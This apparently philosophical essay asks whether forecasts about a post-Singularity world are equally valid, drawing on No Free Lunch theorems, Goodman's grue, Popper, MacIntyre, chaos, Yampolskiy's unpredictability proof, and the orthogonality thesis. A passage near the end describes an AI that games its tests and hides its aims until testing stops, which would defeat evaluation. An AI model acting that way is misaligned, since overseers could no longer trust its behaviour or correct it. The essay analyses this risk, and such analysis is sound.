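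So if all histories are equally likely, every rule will be right half the time on average. Wolpert compares cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on data they haven't seen and choosing the one that does best, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that does worst. Under the theorem's assumption, neither practice is better than the other.

The tie holds only for cases that the predictor hasn't already seen, and only when each guess counts simply as right or wrong. The tie disappears with the log score, because a flat forecast then beats a confident one on average, as it did with the ten bins.

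The most important condition is that every history gets equal weight. Several computer scientists cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald pointed out that if every classification of unseen cases is equally likely, then by definition nobody can learn anything. It is hardly surprising that all ways of learning are equally useless in such a world.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and denies that he advocates it as a description of the real world. He also warns that showing the real world isn't uniform doesn't justify any particular method, because other non-uniform worlds would favour its rival just as much. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that whoever says all methods are equally good has the burden of justifying the equal weights, and they don't think Wolpert has done so.

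I think they are right about the burden, but I don't think experience has already refuted the uniform distribution. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that the theorems make general learning futile, and that this contradicts our experience. But the past success of learning supports its future success only for someone who already treats the past as evidence about the future.

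Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the theorem to whole series of learning problems and prove that, without some initial bias, success on earlier problems gives no information about the next one. They also imagine evolution in a population of creatures that each respond to the day's challenge by a fixed inborn rule, and die if they get it wrong. If all possible rules are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, because every response to the fourth challenge is still equally common among them.

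They propose favouring rules that a short computer program could produce, given all the information one already has. They show that a predictor can do much better than this only if somebody has built information about the answers into it. No computer can carry out the method in full, and other researchers dispute that it deserves special status. Wolpert objects that earlier work of this kind assumes particular starting probabilities. That seems fair, but everyone who learns anything has to assume some too. Nobody can use evidence to argue a person out of the uniform distribution, because under it evidence shouldn't change her predictions, so she can only notice that she doesn't actually predict things that way.

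### Green and grue emeralds

Even a forecaster who relies on the past has to decide which pattern in it to continue. Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". We can call a thing grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both patterns fit the evidence perfectly. But someone who continues the pattern "emeralds are green" expects the first emerald examined after 2050 to be green, while someone who continues "emeralds are grue" expects it to be blue.

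Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date by arguing that this depends on which words you start with. Suppose a people's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2050 and green things that aren't. We would have to mention the date to define "green" for them.

Ebtekar and colleagues have an arithmetical pair that works in the same way. Their numbers run from 0 to 18, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. We learn that an unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The obvious guess is that the rule leaves every number alone, so that 0 becomes 0. But the rule

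*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

fits all three observations too, since the added product is zero each time, and it turns 0 into 9. In all, about 288 quintillion rules fit the observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0.

A pattern's perfect record therefore can't by itself show that the pattern will continue after the Singularity. "People have always traded with one another" and "people trade with one another until machines surpass them" fit history equally well. This removes one reason for preferring continuity, but it doesn't make the two equally likely, because there may be other reasons. Nobody has suggested how the date an emerald is examined could affect its colour, but Good and Vinge did suggest how machines that design better machines could change human affairs, and we can examine that suggestion on its merits.

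### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky uses indifference more constructively. He calls a claim an antiprediction if it sounds bold but only denies that a narrow, familiar possibility will occur. "You won't win the lottery" is one, and a ticket holder who objects that you can't prove it is giving too much attention to one combination out of millions. Yudkowsky thinks "aliens won't look like humans" is another, because it excludes only a tiny region of the space of possible bodies. It can seem daring because television aliens usually have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. He makes the same argument about minds, using the example "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor," which sounds like a specific prediction to people who have never met a mind without one.

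Yudkowsky's most ambitious example concerns how long an AI would take to go from below human intelligence to far above it, if it does so by a runaway process. He guesses that this would take either fewer than 10¹⁵ consecutive processor steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them isn't very wide. At two billion steps a second, that means less than about six days or more than about 160 years. In the slow case, a faster AI would get there first. He calls this "a pretty naive version" of the story.

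This argument has the same problem as the cube factory. He measures the range in powers of ten, which makes the stretch from a week to a century look small. If we instead treat every number of steps up to 10¹⁹ as equally likely, the chance of fewer than 10¹⁵ is one in ten thousand. Even in powers of ten, the answer depends on where the scale begins and ends. If it runs from 10⁹ to 10²⁵, that same stretch gets a quarter of the probability.

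In the comments, one reader thought it reasonable to expect humour in unfamiliar minds, given that humans have it. If some traits are useful to many kinds of mind, the reader argued, those traits will be common, and humans probably have a good share of them. One example was rhyme, which makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in which one word calls up others that sound like it, even though it may seem like a human quirk. Someone replied that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a mind without a social life would have no use for it. Another reader doubted the whole idea of a space of minds, arguing that drawing an axis from humorous to humourless doesn't tell you which arrangements of atoms would work.

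These objections seem right to me. The size of a region in an imagined space is a guide to probability only if something picks points from that space at random. Lottery machines pick balls roughly at random, so "you won't win" is a very safe claim. Evolved bodies aren't a random sample of possible bodies. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages because seeing is useful nearly everywhere there is light, so "they won't have eyes" would be a much worse antiprediction than "they won't have five fingers on each hand". People who design machines don't pick at random either, since they keep the designs that do what they want.

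Antipredictions can still correct a forecaster who has imagined only one kind of future. They also count against the view that all forecasts are equally good. If a million outcomes were equally likely, a forecast that a particular one won't happen would have a 999,999 in a million chance of being right.

### What "equally valid in any direction" has to assume

Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify the claim that forecasts about the world after the Singularity are equally valid in any direction. Someone who makes that claim needs a list of possible futures, a reason to use that list instead of another that would give different answers, and a reason to give every future on it the same weight. If the list consists of complete histories, she must also assume that nothing in the past is a guide to the future.

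A person who gives equal weight to all histories has no grounds for expecting machines to get better, let alone to surpass us. People expect a Singularity because of what has already happened, such as decades of steadily better computers and the enormous difference that human intelligence made to the planet. Suppose that computers have improved in each of the past fifty years. If every history is equally likely, the chance that they will also improve in each of the next ten is 1 in 1,024, the same as if they had never improved at all. With Carnap's other measure, the chance is 51/61, or about 84%.

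She could answer that the equal weights apply only after the Singularity, and that until then she learns from experience like everyone else. This is consistent, but it is a rule of the same form as "grue", because it treats evidence one way before a certain moment and another way afterwards. She would have to explain why we can use evidence to predict that superhuman machines will come, but not to predict anything about what they will do. Any explanation would have to draw on what such machines are like, so she would be claiming to know something about the world after the Singularity. She would also still have to choose between the list that gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting a century and the one that gives it 1%.

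She might instead say that she has no idea how to weigh the possibilities, and decline to give a single number. This position is easier to defend, and some philosophers have developed versions of it that use ranges of probabilities. But it is different from saying that the outcomes are equally likely.

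## Does the growth of knowledge put the far future out of reach?

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history, whether or not machines ever become smarter than people. He outlined the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against "historicism", his word for the belief that social science should forecast history by finding the laws or trends behind it. The outline has five steps:

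1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Rational and scientific methods can't tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can't be a science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

Most of the argument depends on step 2. Popper found that step convincing by itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, gives the example that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would already have made the discovery.

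Popper also published a formal proof, in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer starts working out at nine in the morning what it will print at noon. What it prints will depend on all the computing it does before then, including its work on this question. It can't work through those steps faster than it performs them, so the answer comes too late to be a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to societies of predictors. Takacs reaches a similar conclusion about any physical agent, even a fully deterministic one.

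If the proof works, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either. But the proof concerns detailed predictions that a system makes about itself, so the computer might still be able to predict at nine that it will print a number rather than a poem.

### Predicting the wheel

The best-known version of the argument is in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He takes an example from Popper in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Her companion asks what a wheel is. She describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because she has just done it. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

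The word "radically" limits the claim. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane, but MacIntyre replies that Verne only had to combine two familiar ideas, flight and machines. He adds that he is concerned with predictions that have rational grounds, not lucky prophecies. He concedes a good deal in the first reply, since many forecasts about the Singularity also combine familiar ideas. For example, someone can predict that "machines will design better machines" without having to design such a machine.

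MacIntyre's second argument is that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. He reasons that a computer program that could predict which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a procedure for picking out formulas that have proofs. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this for all of arithmetic. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula. A program could still be right about some of them, or give each a probability and be well calibrated.

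Radical innovation is the first of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The second is that people can't predict what they will do when they haven't yet decided. An observer might predict my choice, but he can't predict his own future choices, which may affect mine. The third is that social life resembles a game in which players try to predict one another while hiding their own plans. The last is pure chance, as when William III died of injuries after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

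MacIntyre also identifies four sources of predictability. People schedule their activities so that others can rely on them. Statistical regularities, such as the rise in colds every winter, hold even when nobody knows their causes. Nature has causal regularities, and so does social life, where a family's class affects its children's chances of an education. He therefore expects human affairs to be partly predictable.

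### Predicting what discoveries do

Popper's third step extends his claim from the growth of knowledge to the whole course of history, and an example from MacIntyre shows why this doesn't follow. A chess player has a twin brother, and the two always make the same moves in the endgame. Someone tells the player that his brother was yesterday in the position he is now in. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but he still doesn't know whether he will move his knight or his bishop. We can therefore predict an event under one description but not under another.

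Forecasters can likewise estimate the rate of discovery even if they can't predict what will be discovered. A patent office can decide how many examiners to hire next year without knowing what anyone will invent. MacIntyre himself says that researchers can explain why discoveries are more common in some periods than in others, and one of his statistical regularities is that well-defined problems tend to be solved sooner when more scientists work on them. The laws of physics also make some limits predictable, because whatever people invent will have to obey them.

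We can also foresee some effects of a discovery without knowing its content. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic bombs more than twenty years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. He got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs kept exploding for days. But he knew that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy, and he saw that a weapon that released it could transform war. His success shows that such forecasts are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed, because it is a single case and is famous because it came true.

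The effects of new knowledge can depend on its content too. MacIntyre argues that nobody could have predicted Alan Turing's work of the 1930s on what machines can compute, so nobody could have predicted the computers that depended on it or their effects on our lives. That seems right about much of what people now do with computers, but it seems people could have predicted, in broad terms, that machines would take over more and more calculation, since Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose calculating machine a century before Turing's work.

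An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, objects to step 2. People in the future will presumably still know most of the mathematics and science we know, so we can predict part of their knowledge. Popper's defenders would answer that he meant only knowledge nobody has yet. The article replies that this defines future knowledge as what we don't know now. Step 2 is then true by definition, but it doesn't show how much of the future depends on this missing knowledge.

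Popper's conclusion was narrower than step 3 suggests. He wrote in the same preface that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists do when they test a theory. He ruled out predictions of history only "to the extent to which" the growth of knowledge may influence it. In a mathematical paper about superintelligences, Hanson made the kind of prediction Popper allowed. If several superintelligences compete for the same resources and only some want to expand, the ones that do will probably end up with most of the resources. Using this to forecast the future also requires an estimate of how likely those conditions are.

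### Masrani against the longtermists

Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, used Popper to attack longtermism, which gives great moral weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he says that Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to Masrani's earlier essays by pointing out that people forecast climate change in 2100, even though inventions nobody has made yet will affect it. Daniel thought predicting the effects of AI was harder but not a different kind of problem.

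Masrani replies that AI forecasts differ from climate forecasts because they use trends rather than laws. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's comet will return in 2061. But trends stop, which is why a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two won't be fifty feet tall at fifty.

Masrani is right that a trend alone is a poor guide to the distant future. As Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology*, every trend depends on conditions, and since we can't be sure we know all of them, we can't say how long the trend will last. But forecasts that use laws also depend on conditions. Masrani mentions some in a footnote, such as no asteroid hitting the comet. He could have added that nobody on Earth moves the comet, which a society with far better technology might do.

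The same is true of the climate. We can use physics to estimate how much a certain amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much people will emit, which depends on politics and on how good solar cells and batteries become. A climate forecast for 2100 therefore combines physical laws with guesses about society and invention. A forecast about the world after the Singularity differs from this in degree. It relies on more guesses and fewer laws, so we should trust it less.

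Daniel's best reply came in the discussion of an earlier post by Masrani, *A case against strong longtermism*, which argued that there are infinitely many possible futures and no proper way to assign probabilities to them. Daniel answered that this would also make it impossible to estimate how many guests will come to his Christmas party, since the party could go in infinitely many ways. For example, a guest might shout any whole number. The host ignores these details and considers only how many people will come. The number of people alive in a trillion years is also a single whole number, and whether anyone can say something useful about it is an empirical question.

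This removes the supposed logical barrier, but it doesn't provide an estimate. The host knows whom he invited and how reliable they are, but nobody has comparable information about the year one trillion.

Masrani calls it reasonable to predict that the sun won't explode tomorrow, but "completely nonsensical" to predict artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, within fifty years. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* (2023), he also defended the prediction of human behaviour by appealing to Popper's own words. But Popper's argument gives him no reason to dismiss the forecast about AI. If nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee that researchers will fail to make the ones they need in the next fifty years. The argument counts equally against confidently predicting such a machine by then and confidently ruling it out, but it allows for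 a probability in between.

### Small errors that grow

Even if nobody learned anything new, some systems would still be hard to predict because tiny errors in measuring them grow quickly. Scientists call this chaos. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather with numbers rounded to three decimal places, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

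If errors double at a steady rate, the time before a forecast becomes useless is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

where *d* is the doubling time, *e* the error at the start and *E* the error at which the forecast is no longer worth having. Suppose errors double every two days. A 1% error then reaches 100% in 2 × log₂(100), or about 13 days. Measuring ten times as accurately adds 2 × log₂(10), which is less than seven days. A forecast for a hundred days ahead would need a starting error of less than one part in a quadrillion.

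In a passage that Masrani quotes, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from lucky hits and the painfully obvious, such as that there will be conflicts. He blames "the butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems." Chaos mainly destroys predictions of single events, such as a war between two particular countries in 2036. The prediction that there will be conflicts is less vulnerable because it describes a general pattern.

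A process can have predictable probabilities even when its distant states can't be predicted. One example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Errors double at each step on average, so two starting numbers that differ by one millionth usually lose all resemblance after about twenty steps. Yet in the long run, from almost any starting point, the number spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. Someone who can't say where it will be at step 1,000 can still give the correct probability for each range. A uniform distribution would give the middle range a probability of 1/2 instead, because that range is twice as wide as either of the others.

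The long-run proportions stay the same only because the rule that produces them stays the same. We can't predict the weather in Chicago on a particular day, but we can predict that next July will be warmer than next January, because the Earth will still be tilted as it goes round the sun. New knowledge can change the rules by which a society works, so long-run averages from before the Singularity may not hold after it.

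### Forecasts that change the outcome

Popper pointed out another difficulty, which is that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. He called this the Oedipus effect. An oracle foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, so he left home to prevent it, and on the road he killed a stranger who turned out to be his real father. The prophecy helped cause the killing. Other forecasts prevent what they predict, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home.

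A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to her forecast. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.8 − 0.6*p* when she announces a chance of *p*. If she announces 80%, so many drivers stay at home that the real chance falls to 32%. If she announces 50%, the real chance is also 50%, so her forecast is still correct after drivers react to it. This won't work if she is predicting someone who is determined to do the opposite of whatever she calls more likely, but she can keep that forecast to herself.

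Prediction is harder when forecasters can change the outcome. In a blog post since replaced by a newer one, Nottingham describes someone who wants an event to happen, estimates its chance under her current plan, dislikes the answer and makes a better plan. Her first forecast is then out of date. Nottingham concludes that forecasters should state which plan they are assuming, which is good advice for people who build AI systems and also predict what those systems will do. The post goes too far when it says that anyone who understands something well enough to predict it confidently should be able to change it. One reader gave the next day's sunrise as a counterexample, since he was confident it would happen and couldn't prevent it.

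### If discovery speeds up

Suppose that superhuman machines make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. In Popper's argument, a forecaster is limited by how many discoveries come before the date she is forecasting, however few years they take. A forecaster who could once say something useful about the next thirty years might then be able to do so only for the next three.

Chaos would shorten the forecasting horizon only in systems that the machines speed up. If errors in predicting a market doubled ten times as fast because machines did all the trading, a forecast that once stayed useful for 13 days would last about 31 hours. Errors in forecasting the weather would still double every two days, unless the machines learned to control the weather. Published forecasts would also go out of date sooner, because machines could read and act on them within seconds.

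A shorter prediction horizon doesn't make all outcomes beyond it equally likely. For example, someone who can no longer predict the number produced by repeatedly applying the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) would still be wrong to give the middle range a 50% chance.

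## Can a less intelligent mind predict a more intelligent one?

Popper's argument applies to every forecaster, however intelligent. The strong Event Horizon thesis depends on a different limit, which applies only to forecasters less intelligent than what they are trying to predict. Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to the thesis, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and you would likewise have to be at least as intelligent as a superintelligence to know what it would do.

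Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of a claim and derives something impossible from it:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever she predicts it would do.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

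Yampolskiy's proof shows only that anyone who claims to predict every decision a superintelligence makes will be wrong at least once, so it allows for a person who gets 99 decisions out of 100 right. He claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even knowing its goals, and he adds that people may still be able to do better than random guessing. His result therefore doesn't imply that all forecasts are equally good.

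Some of a more intelligent mind's choices are easy to predict. If Deep Blue has exactly one way to give checkmate on the next move, a beginner who spots it knows what Deep Blue will play.

The proof's step from predicting a mind's decisions to being as smart as that mind is also questionable. An assistant who keeps a physicist's diary can say where the physicist has decided to be at any hour next week, without knowing any physics. Someone could predict all of a chess program's moves by watching an identical copy run on an identical machine. A defender of the proof could answer that these people rely on intelligence that isn't their own, and that the diary helps only if the physicist is honest. That seems fair, but then the proof applies only to people who have to work out the decisions for themselves.

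The phrase "smarter than" is also a problem, because it suggests that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions this idea, and points out that a specialised program ranks below people on such a scale even when it beats them at its own task. A superintelligence, as defined here, exceeds the best human minds at *nearly* every intellectual task, so people could still match it at a few. Even a machine that is no smarter than us can surprise us. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about a system that is less competent than a human overall, but unpredictable because it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to handle.

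He also mentions Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem applies to programs regardless of their intelligence. It rules out only a method that works for every program, as Church's result did for mathematical formulas. Yampolskiy himself cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted on a larger scale even though nobody can work out their details without running them.

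### Knowing who will win

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would often succeed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the now-closed reference site Arbital, uses this case to describe how someone thinking about a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

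In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explained how someone can expect a better chess player to win without being able to predict that player's moves. He imagined watching Kasparov play a weaker opponent, "Mr. G". As a modest chess player, Yudkowsky could only guess the best move in each position, and his guess would be the same whether it was Kasparov's turn or Mr. G's. His belief that Kasparov is better changes how likely he thinks Kasparov is to win, but not which moves he predicts.

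The rating system that chess players use puts numbers on this. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's, her expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose a club chess player watches a series of games in which one side keeps getting stronger. He predicts fewer of that side's best moves, yet he becomes almost certain who will win. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. That may be true of the moves, but surprise about the result shrinks as the gap grows.

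In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky called this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". He distinguished it from randomness. Each move of a program that picks legal moves at random is also very hard to predict, but its moves aren't aimed at any particular outcome, and it will lose to almost anyone who knows how to play.

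This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can know anything about a smarter mind, but for several reasons it is less useful for predicting what the world will be like.

The expected score of 0.99 is against a much weaker opponent. If two superintelligences with opposed goals were equally strong, we couldn't foresee either the moves or the result, as in the top row of the table. Chess ratings also come from thousands of past games, and no such record exists for superintelligence. A forecaster would have to judge the machine's ability and the difficulty of its task from other evidence. Some tasks are impossible for anyone. Grandmasters can't win with a bare king, and an arbitrarily clever chemist presumably can't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Vinge once suggested that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure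 success, but he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that weren't attainable.

The biggest difficulty is that a chess game has only three possible results, and the moves have little effect on anything after the game. Most goals can be reached in ways that affect the world very differently. Suppose a superintelligence ends malaria at people's request. It might use a vaccine, exterminate mosquitoes, or do something nobody has thought of, and each would leave behind a different world. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or undesirable in themselves. So even a forecaster who is sure of the goal, and sure that the machine will reach it, may know very little about anything the goal doesn't cover. She can predict more when the goal covers more of the world.

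### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote it into the program. According to the LessWrong article, the reply works if people can foresee what a superintelligence will want, because it will probably get what it wants.

Chess also shows what happens without that knowledge. Suppose a grandmaster is rated 800 points above her opponent, but there is a 30% chance that she has taken a bribe to lose. If she is trying to win, her expected score is 0.99. If she is trying to lose, it is close to zero, because it's easy for her to lose on purpose. Her expected score is therefore about

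0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.69

Now suppose that she is trying to win and her opponent may be trying to lose. He would score about 0.01 if he tried to win and 0 if he tried to lose, so his goal hardly affects the result. Greater ability makes the outcome easier to predict for someone who knows the goal, but it also makes the outcome depend much more on the goal. That is a serious problem if we build very able machines without being sure what their goals are.

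We could infer very little about a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Yampolskiy agrees that an agent's final goals can be "completely arbitrary". The reasoning is that intelligence helps an agent work out how to achieve its goals but doesn't supply them. For example, if a programmer reversed the sign of the score that a chess program gives to each position, the program would look just as far ahead, but for ways to lose.

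Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and want to pursue it. If they are right, we could predict such a mind's goals from its intelligence, but only if we already knew what is truly good.

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't make them equally likely. Engineers could build a bridge too weak to hold a person, but they rarely do, and people don't choose goals for machines at random either.

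Bostrom used this idea at the 1998 symposium, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Since we will create the superintelligences, or might even become them, he thought we should be able to influence their values. A forecaster who doesn't know their goal could therefore make a fairly short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is created, with better reasons for some than for others. Bostrom expected the world to settle into a state that maximizes one of these values.

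Bostrom's argument works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, and he acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it different ones. The forecaster must also work out what each value would lead to. Bostrom admitted that this might be hard to calculate, for example when working out which arrangement of the universe would contain the most pleasure.

The builders of a smarter agent have one advantage over outside observers. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, also quoted by Yampolskiy, point out that builders who can't predict the agent's exact actions might still predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design, or choose among consequences by choosing among designs. This works well when the goal can be read from the design, as it could in Deep Blue.

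Developers train today's leading AI systems differently, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Nobody writes down the system's goal where others could look it up, so developers have to infer it, mostly from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to pass its tests may give identical answers for as long as the tests last. This is Goodman's problem with green and grue again, except that a system that can recognise a test has an obvious reason to behave differently afterwards.

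Tests still give some evidence of a machine's goal, and they can catch a system that has bad aims and either can't hide them or doesn't try. They give weaker evidence about a system clever enough to work out what the testers hope to see, so they become less reliable as machines become more intelligent, which is also when their goals matter more.

We might be able to make some forecasts without knowing the machine's final goal, because certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, help with many different ends. For other forecasts, Yudkowsky's reply replaces uncertainty about the machine's actions with uncertainty about its aims. Whether that is progress depends on how much we can learn about those aims before the machine is too powerful to stop.

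### Goldfish and insects

Vinge's claim was also about understanding, which is different from prediction. A driver can predict that her car will stop when she brakes without understanding how brakes work. Geologists understand a good deal about earthquakes but can't predict the day of the next big one.

Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans, the superhuman minds that would come after us, with goldfish trying to understand people. A goldfish lacks the mental capacity to understand human affairs, so seeing a newspaper every day would bring it no closer to knowing what an election is.

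Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, considered a similar comparison with insects and thought it proved less than people supposed. In a July 1998 message that he reposted during the symposium, he pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything. He therefore based the comparison on their instincts, which he suggested contain a fairly detailed model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. The useful question is then whether that model works when the butterfly meets humans.

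Finney thought that insects predict humans reasonably well at the level of detail they deal with. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived by living near us. None of these insects can predict what we will say or build, but they correctly predict some things that affect them. Similarly, we might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

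The examples suggest that a very limited mind can predict a few things about a much greater one. But they are biased toward success, because they include lice and cockroaches, which humans have failed to get rid of. A butterfly's instinct to flee from large moving animals doesn't help it when a developer builds a car park over its meadow. That instinct also took a very long time to evolve, among animals that were already hunting butterflies, and nothing comparable has prepared us for superintelligence.

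People, though, can reason about dangers that none of their ancestors met, while insects can't: a butterfly can't foresee the threat from a car park.

### Is human understanding general?

Hanson thought this advantage was decisive. In his comment for the symposium, he argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have language and can reason about things they have never seen, so they can understand the general nature of many other kinds of mind, including more capable ones. He believed there is a sharp divide between minds that can do this and minds that can't, and that humans are already among those that can.

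Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, written two months earlier, argued that the sciences of mind have produced many concepts for describing humans, animals and computers, which people can combine to imagine many kinds of minds. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is incomprehensible must therefore believe that this work misses the most important concepts, and that minds like ours could never grasp them. Hanson admitted that predicting how all these possible minds would interact is very hard, but he thought that, given enough people and time, humans could understand just about anything important.

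Damien Sullivan argued from the theory of computation that whatever happens in the future will very likely be explainable to us. People can act as a universal Turing machine, which means that with enough paper and patience they can carry out, step by step, any calculation that a computer can.

The condition "enough time" is very important. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Someone who checked one position a second nonstop would need more than six years to go through one second of its work, and the game would be over long before they finished. Following every step also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a clerk could carry out every instruction in a chess program without learning why the program sacrificed a knight. If Hanson and Sullivan are right, people could eventually understand an explanation of what a superintelligence did, but that doesn't mean they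 could have predicted it.

Vinge still leaned towards thinking that the world after the Singularity is unknowable, partly because he thought that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, a possibility that Hanson accepted. A short 1996 essay, which Vinge attached to his reply to the symposium, gives some idea of what he meant. It describes a worldwide network of billions of reasoning systems, many of them superhuman. These form very large minds to work on hard problems, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps no bigger than a human's. Competition is less often fatal there, because the losers continue as parts of something else. Vinge took the idea partly from bacteria, which exchange genes across species, and partly from companies, whose staff mostly survive when they merge or split.

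A world like this would upset many ordinary forecasts. For example, nobody could predict its population without first deciding what counts as one person. Yet Vinge described it in a few paragraphs that a human reader can follow, and even said that minds with slow connections to the rest would keep a recognisable identity. That counts against the idea that radically different minds must be beyond all human description, although he described how these minds are organised, not what they would think about.

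Vinge had also come to take seriously another kind of superhuman, whose self-aware part might be no deeper than ours. This kind would be much easier to imagine. He saw it as an extension of our own situation, since we already rely on unconscious processes for a great deal, including much of our creativity. As a whole, it would still be more creative and competent than any person.

Sullivan thought that such things already exist. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a human chief executive makes decisions that draw on far more work than one mind could do. People can talk to the chief executive and follow her reasons. They can also predict that her company will try to make money. But they usually can't predict next year's product, because that depends on thousands of people whose work she doesn't fully understand. If a superhuman's self-aware part were like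 this, we might enjoy talking to it and still have little idea what it would do next.

People still argue about whether some thoughts will always be beyond human understanding. In the LessWrong post *Why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod asked whether an AI could have such a thought. One reply was that we can judge how dangerous AI is without settling this, because a machine powerful enough to destroy us could do it with thoughts we might eventually have understood. The discussion gives the example of a medieval lord facing a technologist who makes gunpowder. The lord could have learned what gunpowder does as well as anyone, but that ability wouldn't have helped him if he had planned his defences before hearing of it.

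## Do past trends support opposite futures equally well?

A forecaster who doesn't know what a superintelligence would want might still learn something from trends, by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The difficulty is that very different curves can fit the same data. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The other follows an S-curve, which starts in almost the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling, here 1,000. When the exponential has reached *x*, the S-curve has reached

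1,000*x* / (999 + *x*)

| Exponential | S-curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | half |
| 10,000 | 909 | elevenfold |

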